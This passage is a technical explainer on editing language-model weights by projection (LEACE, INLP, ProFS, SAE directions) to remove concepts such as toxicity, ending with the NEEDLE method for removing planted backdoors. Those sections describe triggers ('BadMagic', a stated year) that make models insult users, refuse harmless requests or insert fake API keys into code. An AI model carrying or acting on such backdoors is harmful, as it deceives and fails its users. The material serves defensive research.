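Orthogonal projection uses d twice, first to measure how much to remove and then as the vector to subtract. The general rank-one form separates these roles:

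W′ = (I − cvᵀ)W, with vᵀc = 1

The edit replaces each output u with u − (vᵀu)c. Because vᵀc = 1, the edited output's dot product with v is zero, so applying the edit again changes nothing. The projection is orthogonal when c = v = d and oblique when c and v point in different directions. The equivalence proof still holds in the oblique case, because it relied only on linearity and on the second application having no effect.

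The general form can correct for the gains in models that normalise after the component. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of gains, none of them zero, and choose v = Γd and c = Γ⁻¹d. Then

Γ(I − cvᵀ)u = Γu − d(dᵀΓu)

which is the orthogonal projection of the output after the gains have acted on it. The component now writes nothing along d. The division by size still rescales the rest, so the match with run-time projection is not exact.

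### Iterative nullspace projection

Much of the theory behind these edits comes from concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept such as gender from a model's internal vectors so that classifiers cannot recover it. Its original aim was mostly fairness, such as preventing a hiring system from using gender.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

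"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word embeddings, using 7,500 words with a male bias, 7,500 with a female bias and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier could at first separate the male-biased and female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%.

Removing so many dimensions may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeats the gender experiments but projects out only one direction, the difference between the two group means. This kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did and changed the similarities between other words less, although INLP scored better on one test of bias.

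### Why the class means matter

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, explains why one projection can be enough. Its central theorem states that linear predictors can achieve no lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean vector. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the one used in logistic regression.

Equal class means are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each example with its class mean cannot raise a linear predictor's average loss. If the means are all the same, the predictor then gives every example the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

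Equal means are also necessary. When logistic regression for two classes starts from its best constant guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where p is the share of examples in class 1 and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. If the means differ, a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

The limit to convex losses matters because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still rank one group above another when their means are equal. Suppose nine of ten people in group A score 1, the tenth scores −9, and everyone in group B scores 0. Both means are zero, yet a random member of A outscores a random member of B 90% of the time. Logistic regression would learn nothing from this score, but a cut-off at 0.5 would classify most people correctly.

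### The closed form of LEACE

For two classes, an erasing edit must send the difference between the class means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, to zero. In the rank-one form, this means that c must point along δ. The choice of v remains open, and LEACE uses it to keep the edit small. If μ is the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together, the formula is

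r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This assumes that Σ has an inverse. The general formula also works when Σ has no inverse and when there are more than two classes. It first rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, a step called whitening. It then applies an orthogonal projection and reverses the rescaling.

The formula follows from minimising the average squared change. An edit around the mean subtracts vᵀ(x − μ) copies of c, so its average squared size is

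|c|² · vᵀΣv

With vᵀc fixed at 1, this is smallest when v is proportional to Σ⁻¹c. The norm used to measure length affects only the factor |c|², so the same v is best for every norm that comes from an inner product. The paper proves this for all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), not only rank-one edits.

Its four-point example shows the benefit. The first coordinate has no information about the label, and the second is the sum of the first and the label. The table adds the result of INLP with a maximum-margin classifier.

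| Original point | Label | Orthogonal projection along δ | LEACE | INLP after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 | 3 |

All three methods hide the label. Orthogonal projection deletes the second coordinate. LEACE works out the label by subtracting the first coordinate from the second, and removes only the label. INLP projects out the classifier's direction, (−1, 1), but the class means still differ, so it needs another round, which removes everything that remains.

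In language models, LEACE also does less damage than simple orthogonal projection. The experiment below removed information about parts of speech from the input to every layer, fitting the edits one layer at a time because each edit changes what later layers receive. The figures are losses in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column uses SAL, an earlier method that projects orthogonally around zero.

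| Model | No edit | Random subspace removed | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Removing a random subspace of the same rank had almost no effect, so most of the damage comes from what the removed directions represent. LEACE still left Pythia-12B worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.66. The concept removed is unusually broad, and removing a narrow behaviour should do less damage.

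Oblique projection can lengthen vectors, as when LEACE moves (1, 0) to (1, 1). In early experiments, repeated edits made the residual stream grow without limit in some models. The remedy was to mix the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector. Both matrices send δ to zero, so the mixture does too.

### Partial strength

A researcher who wants to weaken a behaviour without removing it can use

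W′ = (I − α ddᵀ)W

When α is between 0 and 1, the edit keeps a fraction 1 − α of the component's output along d. At α = 1 it removes the output along d completely, which is full projection, and at α = 2 it reverses its sign.

Removing only a fraction α of the component along d from the weights is not equivalent to removing the same fraction at run time, because the run-time version acts on the component repeatedly. In a 30-layer model, it acts 61 times, once after the embedding and twice in each layer. With α = 0.1, it leaves 0.16% of the embedding's component along d, while the weight edit leaves 90%.

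A newly trained classifier can fully compensate for a partial edit by giving d a larger weight. The edit can still change the model's behaviour, because the later layers keep their old weights and receive a weaker signal along d.

### Projection around the mean

Plain projection sets the stream's component along d to zero, which may be far from its usual value. Zeroing a neuron can likewise move its activation far from its usual value.

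Projection around the mean sets the part along d to its average instead:

h′ = h − d dᵀ(h − μ)

Setting the component along d to its mean, dᵀμ, instead of zero reduces the average squared change from Var(dᵀh) + (dᵀμ)² to Var(dᵀh). Researchers can build this into the weights by projecting d out of every writing matrix, as before, and then adding the constant d(dᵀμ) to every token's embedding. If the mean varies between layers, an extra bias in each layer can add the difference.

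The mean should be computed on text without the unwanted behaviour, or the constant will restore some of that behaviour. NEEDLE avoids this problem by making its backdoor direction d perpendicular to μ, the mean activation on ordinary responses. Because dᵀμ is then zero, projecting around zero and around the mean give the same result.

### What survives and what is lost

After a full projection, the part of the stream along d is constant, so it carries no information. Traces of the concept can survive in other directions, in forms that linear classifiers miss. Suppose one group always has the value 0 along another direction, while a second group has 1 or −1 equally often. The means are equal, but squaring the value separates the groups perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, after INLP, a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy from the embeddings on which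 the linear classifier had failed.

A transformer's non-linear layers could in principle use these traces. Whether the behaviour persists depends on whether the model's existing weights do use them, and a new classifier's success does not show that they do. Further training could teach the model to use the traces or to write along d again.

Some methods try to erase non-linear traces as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still uses an orthogonal projection but trains it to remove them. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that the trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving other information depends on the model. When its method had labels for the task to be preserved, it could erase gender from LLaMA's representations of biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy at predicting professions. The trade-off was worse for BERT,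 an older model. The LEACE researchers suspect that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the data, unless its designer knows in detail how the data arose.

Projection also removes every other use of the direction and weakens useful features that overlap with it. LEACE does not prevent this because it minimises the average change over all the data, and a rare but important use of the direction adds little to that average. Constrained versions protect chosen information. For example, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses an oblique projection that preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label.

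## Estimating the direction or subspace to remove

How well a projection works depends on how closely the chosen direction d matches the unwanted behaviour. To estimate d, researchers usually run the model on texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, then compare its activations on the two sets.

### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is a difference of averages. If μ₊ is the model's mean activation on texts with the behaviour and μ₋ its mean on texts without it, then

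δ = μ₊ − μ₋ and d = δ / |δ|

Another option is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weight vector, scaled to length 1, as d.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs texts in pairs, such as a toxic and a non-toxic version of the same passage. The researcher subtracts the activations within each pair, which gives N differences t₁ to t_N. SVD then finds the unit vector v that maximises

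(t₁·v)² + … + (t_N·v)²

followed by the best vector perpendicular to the first, and so on. The first k of these singular vectors span a subspace of rank k, whereas a difference between two averages gives only one direction.

### Confounded directions

Two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour usually differ in other ways too. For example, toxic texts from an internet forum may also be more informal than non-toxic texts from an encyclopedia, and the model may represent toxicity and informality along different axes.

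| Text | Toxicity | Informality |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Toxic 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Non-toxic 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Non-toxic 2 | 0 | −2 |

The averages are (4, 3) and (0, 0), so their normalised difference is d = (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of toxicity and informality. Projecting d out of a neuron that writes only informality changes its output vector from (0, 5) to (−2.4, 3.2). The neuron loses 36% of its informality and now reduces toxicity. A neuron that writes only toxicity goes from (5, 0) to (1.8, −2.4), so it keeps 36% of its toxic output. The edit therefore damages the model's style and leaves some of the toxicity in place.

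If topic, length or any other property differs on average between the two sets, that difference will also contribute to d. Collecting more texts from the same sources does not help, because the difference remains.

On these four texts, the linear classifier with the widest margin has weights along (1, 0), which is pure toxicity, because toxicity separates the two sets cleanly while their ranges of informality overlap. If the two columns of the table were swapped, the weights would lie entirely along informality. The weights depend on which feature most reliably separates the two sets, and that feature may not be the behaviour to be removed.

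Careful pairing helps more. If every toxic text had an equally informal partner, each difference would be (4, 0), and both the mean difference and SVD would recover toxicity exactly. However, SVD is more sensitive to imperfect pairs, because large random differences between partners can outweigh a small consistent one. If the two differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), informality cancels in their average, which is (1, 0). SVD squares the values before adding them, which gives 2 for toxicity and 18 for informality, so its first singular vector points entirely along informality.

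*PRISM-Delta* is a method for increasing a model's attention to highlighted parts of a prompt. To try to cancel shared structure, it computes one cross-covariance matrix for positive examples and another for negative ones, then decomposes the difference between the two.

### The ProFS algorithm

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, use SVD to reduce toxicity. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), takes non-toxic passages from Wikipedia and pairs each with a toxic counterpart that a language model generated. It then repeats these steps for each layer it edits:

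1. Run the model on N pairs and record one activation vector per text. Stack the vectors for toxic texts as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and those for non-toxic texts as the rows of X⁻. Subtract to get T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻.
2. Compute μ, the mean of the rows of X⁻, and project it out of every difference: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/|μ|²).
3. Apply SVD to T and keep the first k singular vectors, v₁ to v_k. Add up their projection matrices: P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.
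4. Replace the layer's MLP output matrix W with (I − P)W.

The reasoning behind the first two steps is a simple model of what an activation contains:

toxic text: x⁺ = a⁺μ + toxic part + context + noise

non-toxic text: x⁻ = a⁻μ + context + noise

Subtracting one partner from the other cancels their shared context but leaves (a⁺ − a⁻)μ, which the second step removes. Only the toxic part and the noise remain, and SVD is a good way to find a few strong directions in noisy data.

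Real pairs fit this model only roughly. One published example pairs a passage about a policy of national netball associations with a counterpart about a cancelled netball tournament, and Uppaal and colleagues note that some of the counterparts are not entirely toxic. Context can therefore leak into the differences. To check for this, they scored every token in the vocabulary by its dot product with each singular vector. In layer 14 of GPT-2, the top tokens for the first two vectors were mostly swear words and insults. The top tokens for the third included "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and those for the fourth included "nation" and "globalization". A larger k would therefore have removed general topics as well.

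The same check linked μ to commas, "the" and "and". When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the second step, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for the full method. But its perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense, so the lower toxicity score means little.

In a web explainer of the same title, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) at one point define μ as the mean of the differences instead. Projecting out that mean would delete the direction that a mean-difference estimator estimates, so the definition in the original paper is safer to follow.

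### Token position, layer and rank

According to the explainer, ProFS records activations at the last token of each text. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's residual stream can contain information from the whole text. Researchers can also average over all tokens, which gives more weight to words that appear early.

ProFS estimates a separate subspace for each layer, and the choice of layers to edit has a large effect. The results below are for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Before editing, its toxicity was 48.0% and its perplexity was 29.7.

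| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model much more toxic. Uppaal and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that lower layers process shallow features of text and higher layers process its meaning. The paper gives the starting layer for GPT-2 as 11 in the main text and 15 in the appendix, but its headline score matches the run on layers 15–24.

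Researchers often choose the rank by plotting the singular values in descending order and looking for the point where they level off, but this is subjective and unreliable in high dimensions. Uppaal and colleagues instead used ScreeNot, a statistical method that chooses the rank giving the most accurate reconstruction of noisy data. It most often suggested 2 or 3. Because their goal was to remove toxicity rather than reconstruct data, they used this only as a starting point and tested several values on held-out data. They settled on rank 2 for GPT-2 and rank 10 for the larger models. Too low a rank leaves some of the toxicity in place, while too high a rank removes useful abilities. Broader behaviours may need more directions. The explainer reports a higher rank for general harmlessness than for toxicity, and NEEDLE uses four directions for refusals alone.

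### Results against preference training

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. The researchers measured toxicity as a classifier's score for the model's continuations of prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS |
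|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

ProFS removed more toxicity than DPO from every model except Mistral-SFT, a version of Mistral further trained on instructions, though neither method removed much from OPT. ProFS also raised perplexity more than DPO did on every model except OPT. The two methods therefore made different tradeoffs between toxicity and perplexity, and a stronger DPO setting might have produced results closer to those of ProFS.

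On the four larger models, ProFS changed average accuracy across seven standard tests by less than one percentage point, but some individual scores changed more. For example, Mistral 7B lost 3 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, while DPO left that score unchanged.

The clearest advantage of ProFS was in how little data it needed. With 50 pairs, it lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO reached only 47.4%. Even with 1,000 pairs, DPO was at 37.6%. The theory behind ProFS suggests why so few are enough. For a single toxic direction and random noise, the upper bound on the error of the estimate is proportional to

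1/√N + 1/√D

where D is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Once N is larger than D, more pairs bring little improvement because the second term stays the same.

### Flipped labels

Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in some of the pairs. When half the labels were flipped, DPO increased GPT-2's toxicity to 51.4%, whereas ProFS still reduced it to 28.2%.

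This is because SVD never uses the labels within a pair. Swapping them changes a difference t to −t, which leaves (t·v)² unchanged. The labels affect μ, but the average toxic and non-toxic activations in GPT-2 point in almost the same direction. Flipping every label would therefore leave the edit almost unchanged, whereas a mean difference shrinks towards zero as the share of flipped labels approaches half.

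ProFS removes whatever differs most between paired examples, regardless of which one is toxic. This makes it robust to wrong labels but vulnerable to badly matched pairs, where the largest difference may not be toxicity.

### ProFS as a denoised DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS and DPO do much the same thing. They consider a simplified model in which a single weight matrix W connects an activation x to the next token y. Each token has an output vector w_y. The first DPO step then follows a gradient proportional to the average over all pairs of

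w_y⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − w_y⁻(x⁻)ᵀ

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the next tokens in the toxic and non-toxic texts. If each activation consists of the parts listed earlier, this expression contains the toxic part, but also μ, the context and the noise. The context does not cancel as it does in ProFS, because the two tokens have different output vectors. DPO has to average the noise away over many examples, while SVD separates most of it out at once. In this sense, ProFS resembles a DPO step with less noise.

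To test the argument on GPT-2, they measured how much of DPO's first gradient lay in the ProFS subspace. The share was well above that for a random matrix and was larger in later layers and with more training pairs. This supports some overlap between the methods, but only for the first step of DPO training, which normally takes many steps.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) examines models after DPO training and attributes the reduction in toxicity to shifts across all MLP neurons, some of which lower toxicity while others promote its opposite. Shifting activations along a toxicity direction, with the change similarly spread across neurons, reduced toxicity more than DPO did and preserved perplexity, so one direction can account for much of DPO's effect.

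### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Researchers could also take directions from an already trained sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction represents a feature, and many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tested whether such directions capture what training changes in the weights. They trained a LoRA adapter on 3,865 number theory problems and added the resulting weight change to Gemma-3-4B, either whole or after projecting it onto features that were more active on number theory than on other subjects. The edit was meant to add a skill, so the results are only indirect evidence about removing one. Size in the table is the Frobenius norm, the square root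 of the sum of the squared entries.

| Weight change added | Layers | Share of size kept | Accuracy on number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 34 | – | 29.6% |
| Whole | 34 of 34 | 100% | 30.0% |
| Whole | 14 of 34 | 100% | 39.4% |
| Projected onto three SAE directions | 14 of 34 | about 2.1% | 33.9% |

The projection kept about 2% of the weight change, and the remaining gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. An SAE with 16 times as many features kept 3.5% and did no better. The full weight change outperformed the projected one in all seven mathematical subjects that Lei and colleagues tested.

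They attribute the loss to a mismatch between SAE directions, which describe the activations a model produces, and weight changes, which describe how its computations differ. Using only three directions also matters. In this model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream, three random directions would keep about √(3/2560), or 3.4%, of the size of a weight change, and the SAE directions did no better. The best three directions for any one matrix would have kept at least √(3/16), or 43%, because the adapter changes each matrix by an update of rank 16.

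Projecting the three SAE directions out of the adapter would reduce its size by less than 0.1% and would probably leave most of the skill intact.

The SAE was more useful for choosing layers. The 14 layers in the table each had a feature at least four times as active on number theory as on other subjects. Raising that threshold to 4.5 left 11 layers and almost eliminated the gain. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) instead gives each layer its own weight when adding a skill to a model or making the model forget one.

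Other researchers think SAE directions can work if they are used differently. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to patterns in the input from features that have a clear effect on the output. They argue that earlier attempts did worse because they chose features only by the input. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses SAE directions as the starting point for a LoRA adapter, which further training can adjust. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, accept that SAEs may be weaker for acting on known concepts but consider them especially good at discovering unknown ones. On that view, a researcher could use an SAE to find an unexpected behaviour, then estimate its direction from matched pairs.

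### Edits that work through an unused pathway

A direction can change the model's behaviour when edited even if the model never used it to produce that behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for subspace activation patching, which copies only the part of an activation along a direction v from one prompt to another. If h_A and h_B are a component's activations on prompts A and B, patching changes h_B to

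h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

If the model then answers as it would for prompt A, v may represent whatever distinguishes the prompts, or it may be a mixture of two unrelated directions. One, called disconnected, differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The other, called dormant, could change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

Suppose the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Prompt A gives (2, 0), prompt B gives (−2, 0), and v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along v from A to B produces (0, 2). The change in the first coordinate does not affect later layers, but the second coordinate is now 2, a value that neither prompt produces. The output changes because the patch has activated a pathway that is inactive on both prompts.

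Projection can have the same effect. Removing v from the activation on prompt A turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), so later layers receive −1 along the dormant direction. The unwanted behaviour might disappear in tests while the mechanism that normally produces it remains intact.

There are many opportunities for this in MLP layers. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on what the layer writes. For example, Makelov and colleagues studied a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name, and optimised a direction in an MLP layer for its effect on the output. The direction they found seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributed very little.

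Patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. This could explain why, in research on editing facts, such edits worked even in layers that did not appear to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also fit it. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. For instance, a behaviour might depend on two parts of a component whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues also considered this possibility but thought it unlikely that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs.

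The algebra holds whichever side is right, but the problem affects some estimators more than others. Activations have the same value along a dormant direction on both sets of texts, so that direction adds nothing to a mean difference or to the singular vectors of paired differences. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for v by optimising its effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues also argue that directions in the residual stream, where ProFS makes its edits, are less prone to the problem than directions among MLP neurons.

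For a direction v among neurons, researchers can test whether v mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one by deleting the part of v that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero and patching again. If v was such a mixture, only the dormant direction remains, and patching along it should have almost no effect.

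## Removing a direction while keeping the ones that overlap it

Researchers can reduce the damage projection does to overlapping directions by specifying the useful ones in advance and changing only the parts of the output that lie outside them.

### The constrained edit

Let b be a unit vector along the unwanted direction, and let the columns of R be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to protect. The edited matrix W′ should meet two conditions:

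bᵀW′ = 0, so the component writes nothing along b

RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so its output in the protected subspace stays the same

The second condition means that the edit may subtract only vectors perpendicular to R. The part of b that is perpendicular to R is

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

and the constrained edit subtracts a multiple of u from every column of W:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|²

This is the general rank-one form described earlier, which measures along one direction and subtracts along another. It meets the first condition because bᵀu = |u|², so bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0. It meets the second because Rᵀu = Rᵀb − Rᵀb = 0.

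Suppose b = (0.8, 0.6), the protected direction is r = (1, 0), and a neuron has output vector (1, 1). Then u = (0, 0.6).

| Edit | Output vector | Part along b | Part along r | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain projection | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0 | −0.12 | 1.4 |
| Constrained edit | (1, −1.33) | 0 | 1 | 2.33 |

Plain projection nearly erases the neuron's output along r, while the constrained edit preserves it exactly. To do this, the constrained edit moves the second coordinate from 1 to −1.33. If the model also used that axis for something nobody thought to protect, the constrained edit would disrupt that use more than plain projection does.

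The constrained edit changes an output vector w by a length of |bᵀw|/|u|, compared with |bᵀw| for plain projection. The overlap between b and the protected subspace is |Rᵀb|, the cosine of the angle between them, so |u| = √(1 − overlap²). An overlap of 0.8 makes the edit 1.67 times as large as plain projection, and an overlap of 0.99 makes it 7.1 times as large. If b lies entirely inside the protected subspace, u is zero and no edit can both remove b and preserve that subspace.

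No smaller edit would work. Any permitted change Δ is perpendicular to R, so bᵀΔ = uᵀΔ. This must equal −bᵀw, and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so Δ must be at least |bᵀw|/|u| long.

### How NEEDLE applies it to backdoors

NEEDLE, the backdoor-removal method from the preprint *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, uses the constrained edit to keep the model refusing harmful requests. It requires the model's weights and the trigger, but not the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model.

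The researchers planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each backdoor paired one of three behaviours (insulting the user, refusing harmless requests or inserting a fake API key into code) with one of two triggers (the word "BadMagic" or an opening statement of the current year).

To estimate b, they usually compare the model's activations, averaged over all response tokens, on 100 prompts with and without the trigger. After they projected this averaged direction out of Gemma, the insult backdoor still worked on 5.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 100% when they took the direction from the last prompt token instead.

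The protected subspace has rank 4. Its first direction is the mean difference between refused and compliant responses to harmful prompts, and the other three come from an SVD of the remaining paired differences. The table shows why one direction would not be enough. The overlaps are averages over the edited layers for the "BadMagic" trigger, and the last column gives |u|, calculated from those averages using the formula.

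| Backdoor | Model | Overlap with first refusal direction | Overlap with all four | Size of edit relative to plain projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake API key | Gemma | 0.09 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| Fake API key | Qwen | 0.07 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| Insults | Gemma | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Insults | Qwen | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Gemma | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.27 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Qwen | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.96 |

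A random direction in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional stream would overlap a four-dimensional subspace by about 0.04, so even the API-key backdoor overlaps with refusals more than chance would predict. Extending the subspace from four to ten directions added only 0.03–0.11 to the overlap.

### Correcting the drift between layers

Keeping RᵀW fixed does not fully protect refusals. Edits to earlier layers change a component's internal activations z, which can still change its output Wz in the protected subspace.

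NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After projecting b out of a layer, it measures the drift s, which is the difference between the original and edited streams within the refusal subspace. It then adds a correction to the layer's MLP output matrix:

ΔW = VC, where V = R − u(bᵀR)/|u|²

Adding output along the columns of R would restore some of the output along b, because R and b overlap. The columns of V have the same projections onto the protected subspace as those of R but are perpendicular to b. In the worked example, V is (1, −1.33), so adding any multiple of it changes the output along r and leaves the output along b at zero.

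The matrix C sets how much of each column to add, given the MLP's neuron activations z. The researchers fit it by ridge regression, which minimises

the sum over sampled tokens of |Cz − s|², plus λ|C|²

The penalty λ favours small corrections and makes the solution unique. Without it, the problem would have many solutions, because the MLP has more neurons than there are sampled tokens.

Gemma normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the two conditions on the weights do not carry over exactly to the stream. The correction accounts for this with a linear approximation of the normalisation step.

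### NEEDLE against fine-tuning

The preprint compares NEEDLE with four defences that train the model further. Clean fine-tuning uses 100 ordinary examples. Overwrite fine-tuning inserts the trigger into the same examples so the model learns to ignore it. CROW adds a penalty that encourages similar activations in consecutive layers. BD-VAX trains clean and backdoored variants of the model, uses their differences to find and suppress suspicious components, and then fine-tunes.

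Each cell gives the average over six backdoors for Gemma and then for Qwen. A negative capability loss is a gain.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Loss of capability | Change in harmful responses (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% and 99.1% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% and 5.0% | 0.5% and 0.7% | +4.0 and −3.7 | 0.03 and 0.11 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% and 65.4% | −0.8% and −2.0% | +1.4 and −2.4 | 0.54 and 0.57 |
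| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.4% and 29.6% | −0.7% and −1.9% | +6.0 and +3.4 | 0.50 and 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.0% and 63.3% | 14.8% and 4.5% | +19.8 and +3.6 | 0.64 and 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% and 27.8% | −1.6% and −3.9% | +6.5 and +1.4 | 0.73 and 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest attack success rate and KL divergence on both models, but the KL comparison favours small edits because it measures distance from the backdoored model. If fine-tuning repairs damage from the backdoor training, that repair also counts as a shift. Three of the four baselines did improve capability slightly.

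Some of the averages combine very different results from different backdoors. On Qwen, NEEDLE's apparent improvement in safety comes from a single backdoor, where harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. They rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other five.

Overwrite fine-tuning, the only baseline that uses the trigger, reduced the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less but left the API-key backdoor at 84% to 92%. Its training examples were general instructions, while NEEDLE estimated the API-key direction from coding prompts. Overwrite fine-tuning might have done better with coding examples.

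The main experiments planted the backdoors with rank-8 LoRA adapters, which could have made them unusually easy to capture with one direction. To check this, the researchers planted the insult backdoor through full fine-tuning, and NEEDLE still reduced its success rate from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with a LoRA backdoor, NEEDLE reduced the success rate from 100% to 0.5% without increasing harmful responses.

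### How much the protection helps

The next table compares versions of the edit on Gemma's insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger.

| Version | Attack success rate | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for refusals | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Four protected, all layers edited in one step | 3.0% | 7.1 points |
| Four protected, no ridge correction | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
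| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Protecting four directions accounted for most of the improvement. The ridge correction lowered the rise in harmful responses by a further 0.9 points, or about 7 of the 749 test prompts, so its benefit is uncertain. Replacing ridge regression with other kinds of regression also made little difference. On Qwen, harmful responses rose by 12.8 points without protection and 4.0 with the full method, which suggests the benefit of protection is not specific to Gemma.

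### When the backdoor is itself a refusal

NEEDLE was least reliable on the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. Success rates after the edit were 0% and 6.5% for the two triggers on Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. The unwanted behaviour here is nearly the same as the protected one, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other.

The researchers estimated b differently for this backdoor. They ran the model twice on the same ordinary response, once after the prompt with the trigger and once after the prompt without it, because comparing triggered with ordinary responses would mostly measure the difference between refusing and complying. The remaining difference comes from the trigger, but it is weak. On Gemma, it was two to four orders of magnitude smaller than for the insult backdoor.

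Overwrite fine-tuning reduced this backdoor to 0.5% in all four tests, but harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. Some of that rise may be unavoidable, because a backdoor that produces refusals can also suppress harmful responses, and removing it ends that effect.

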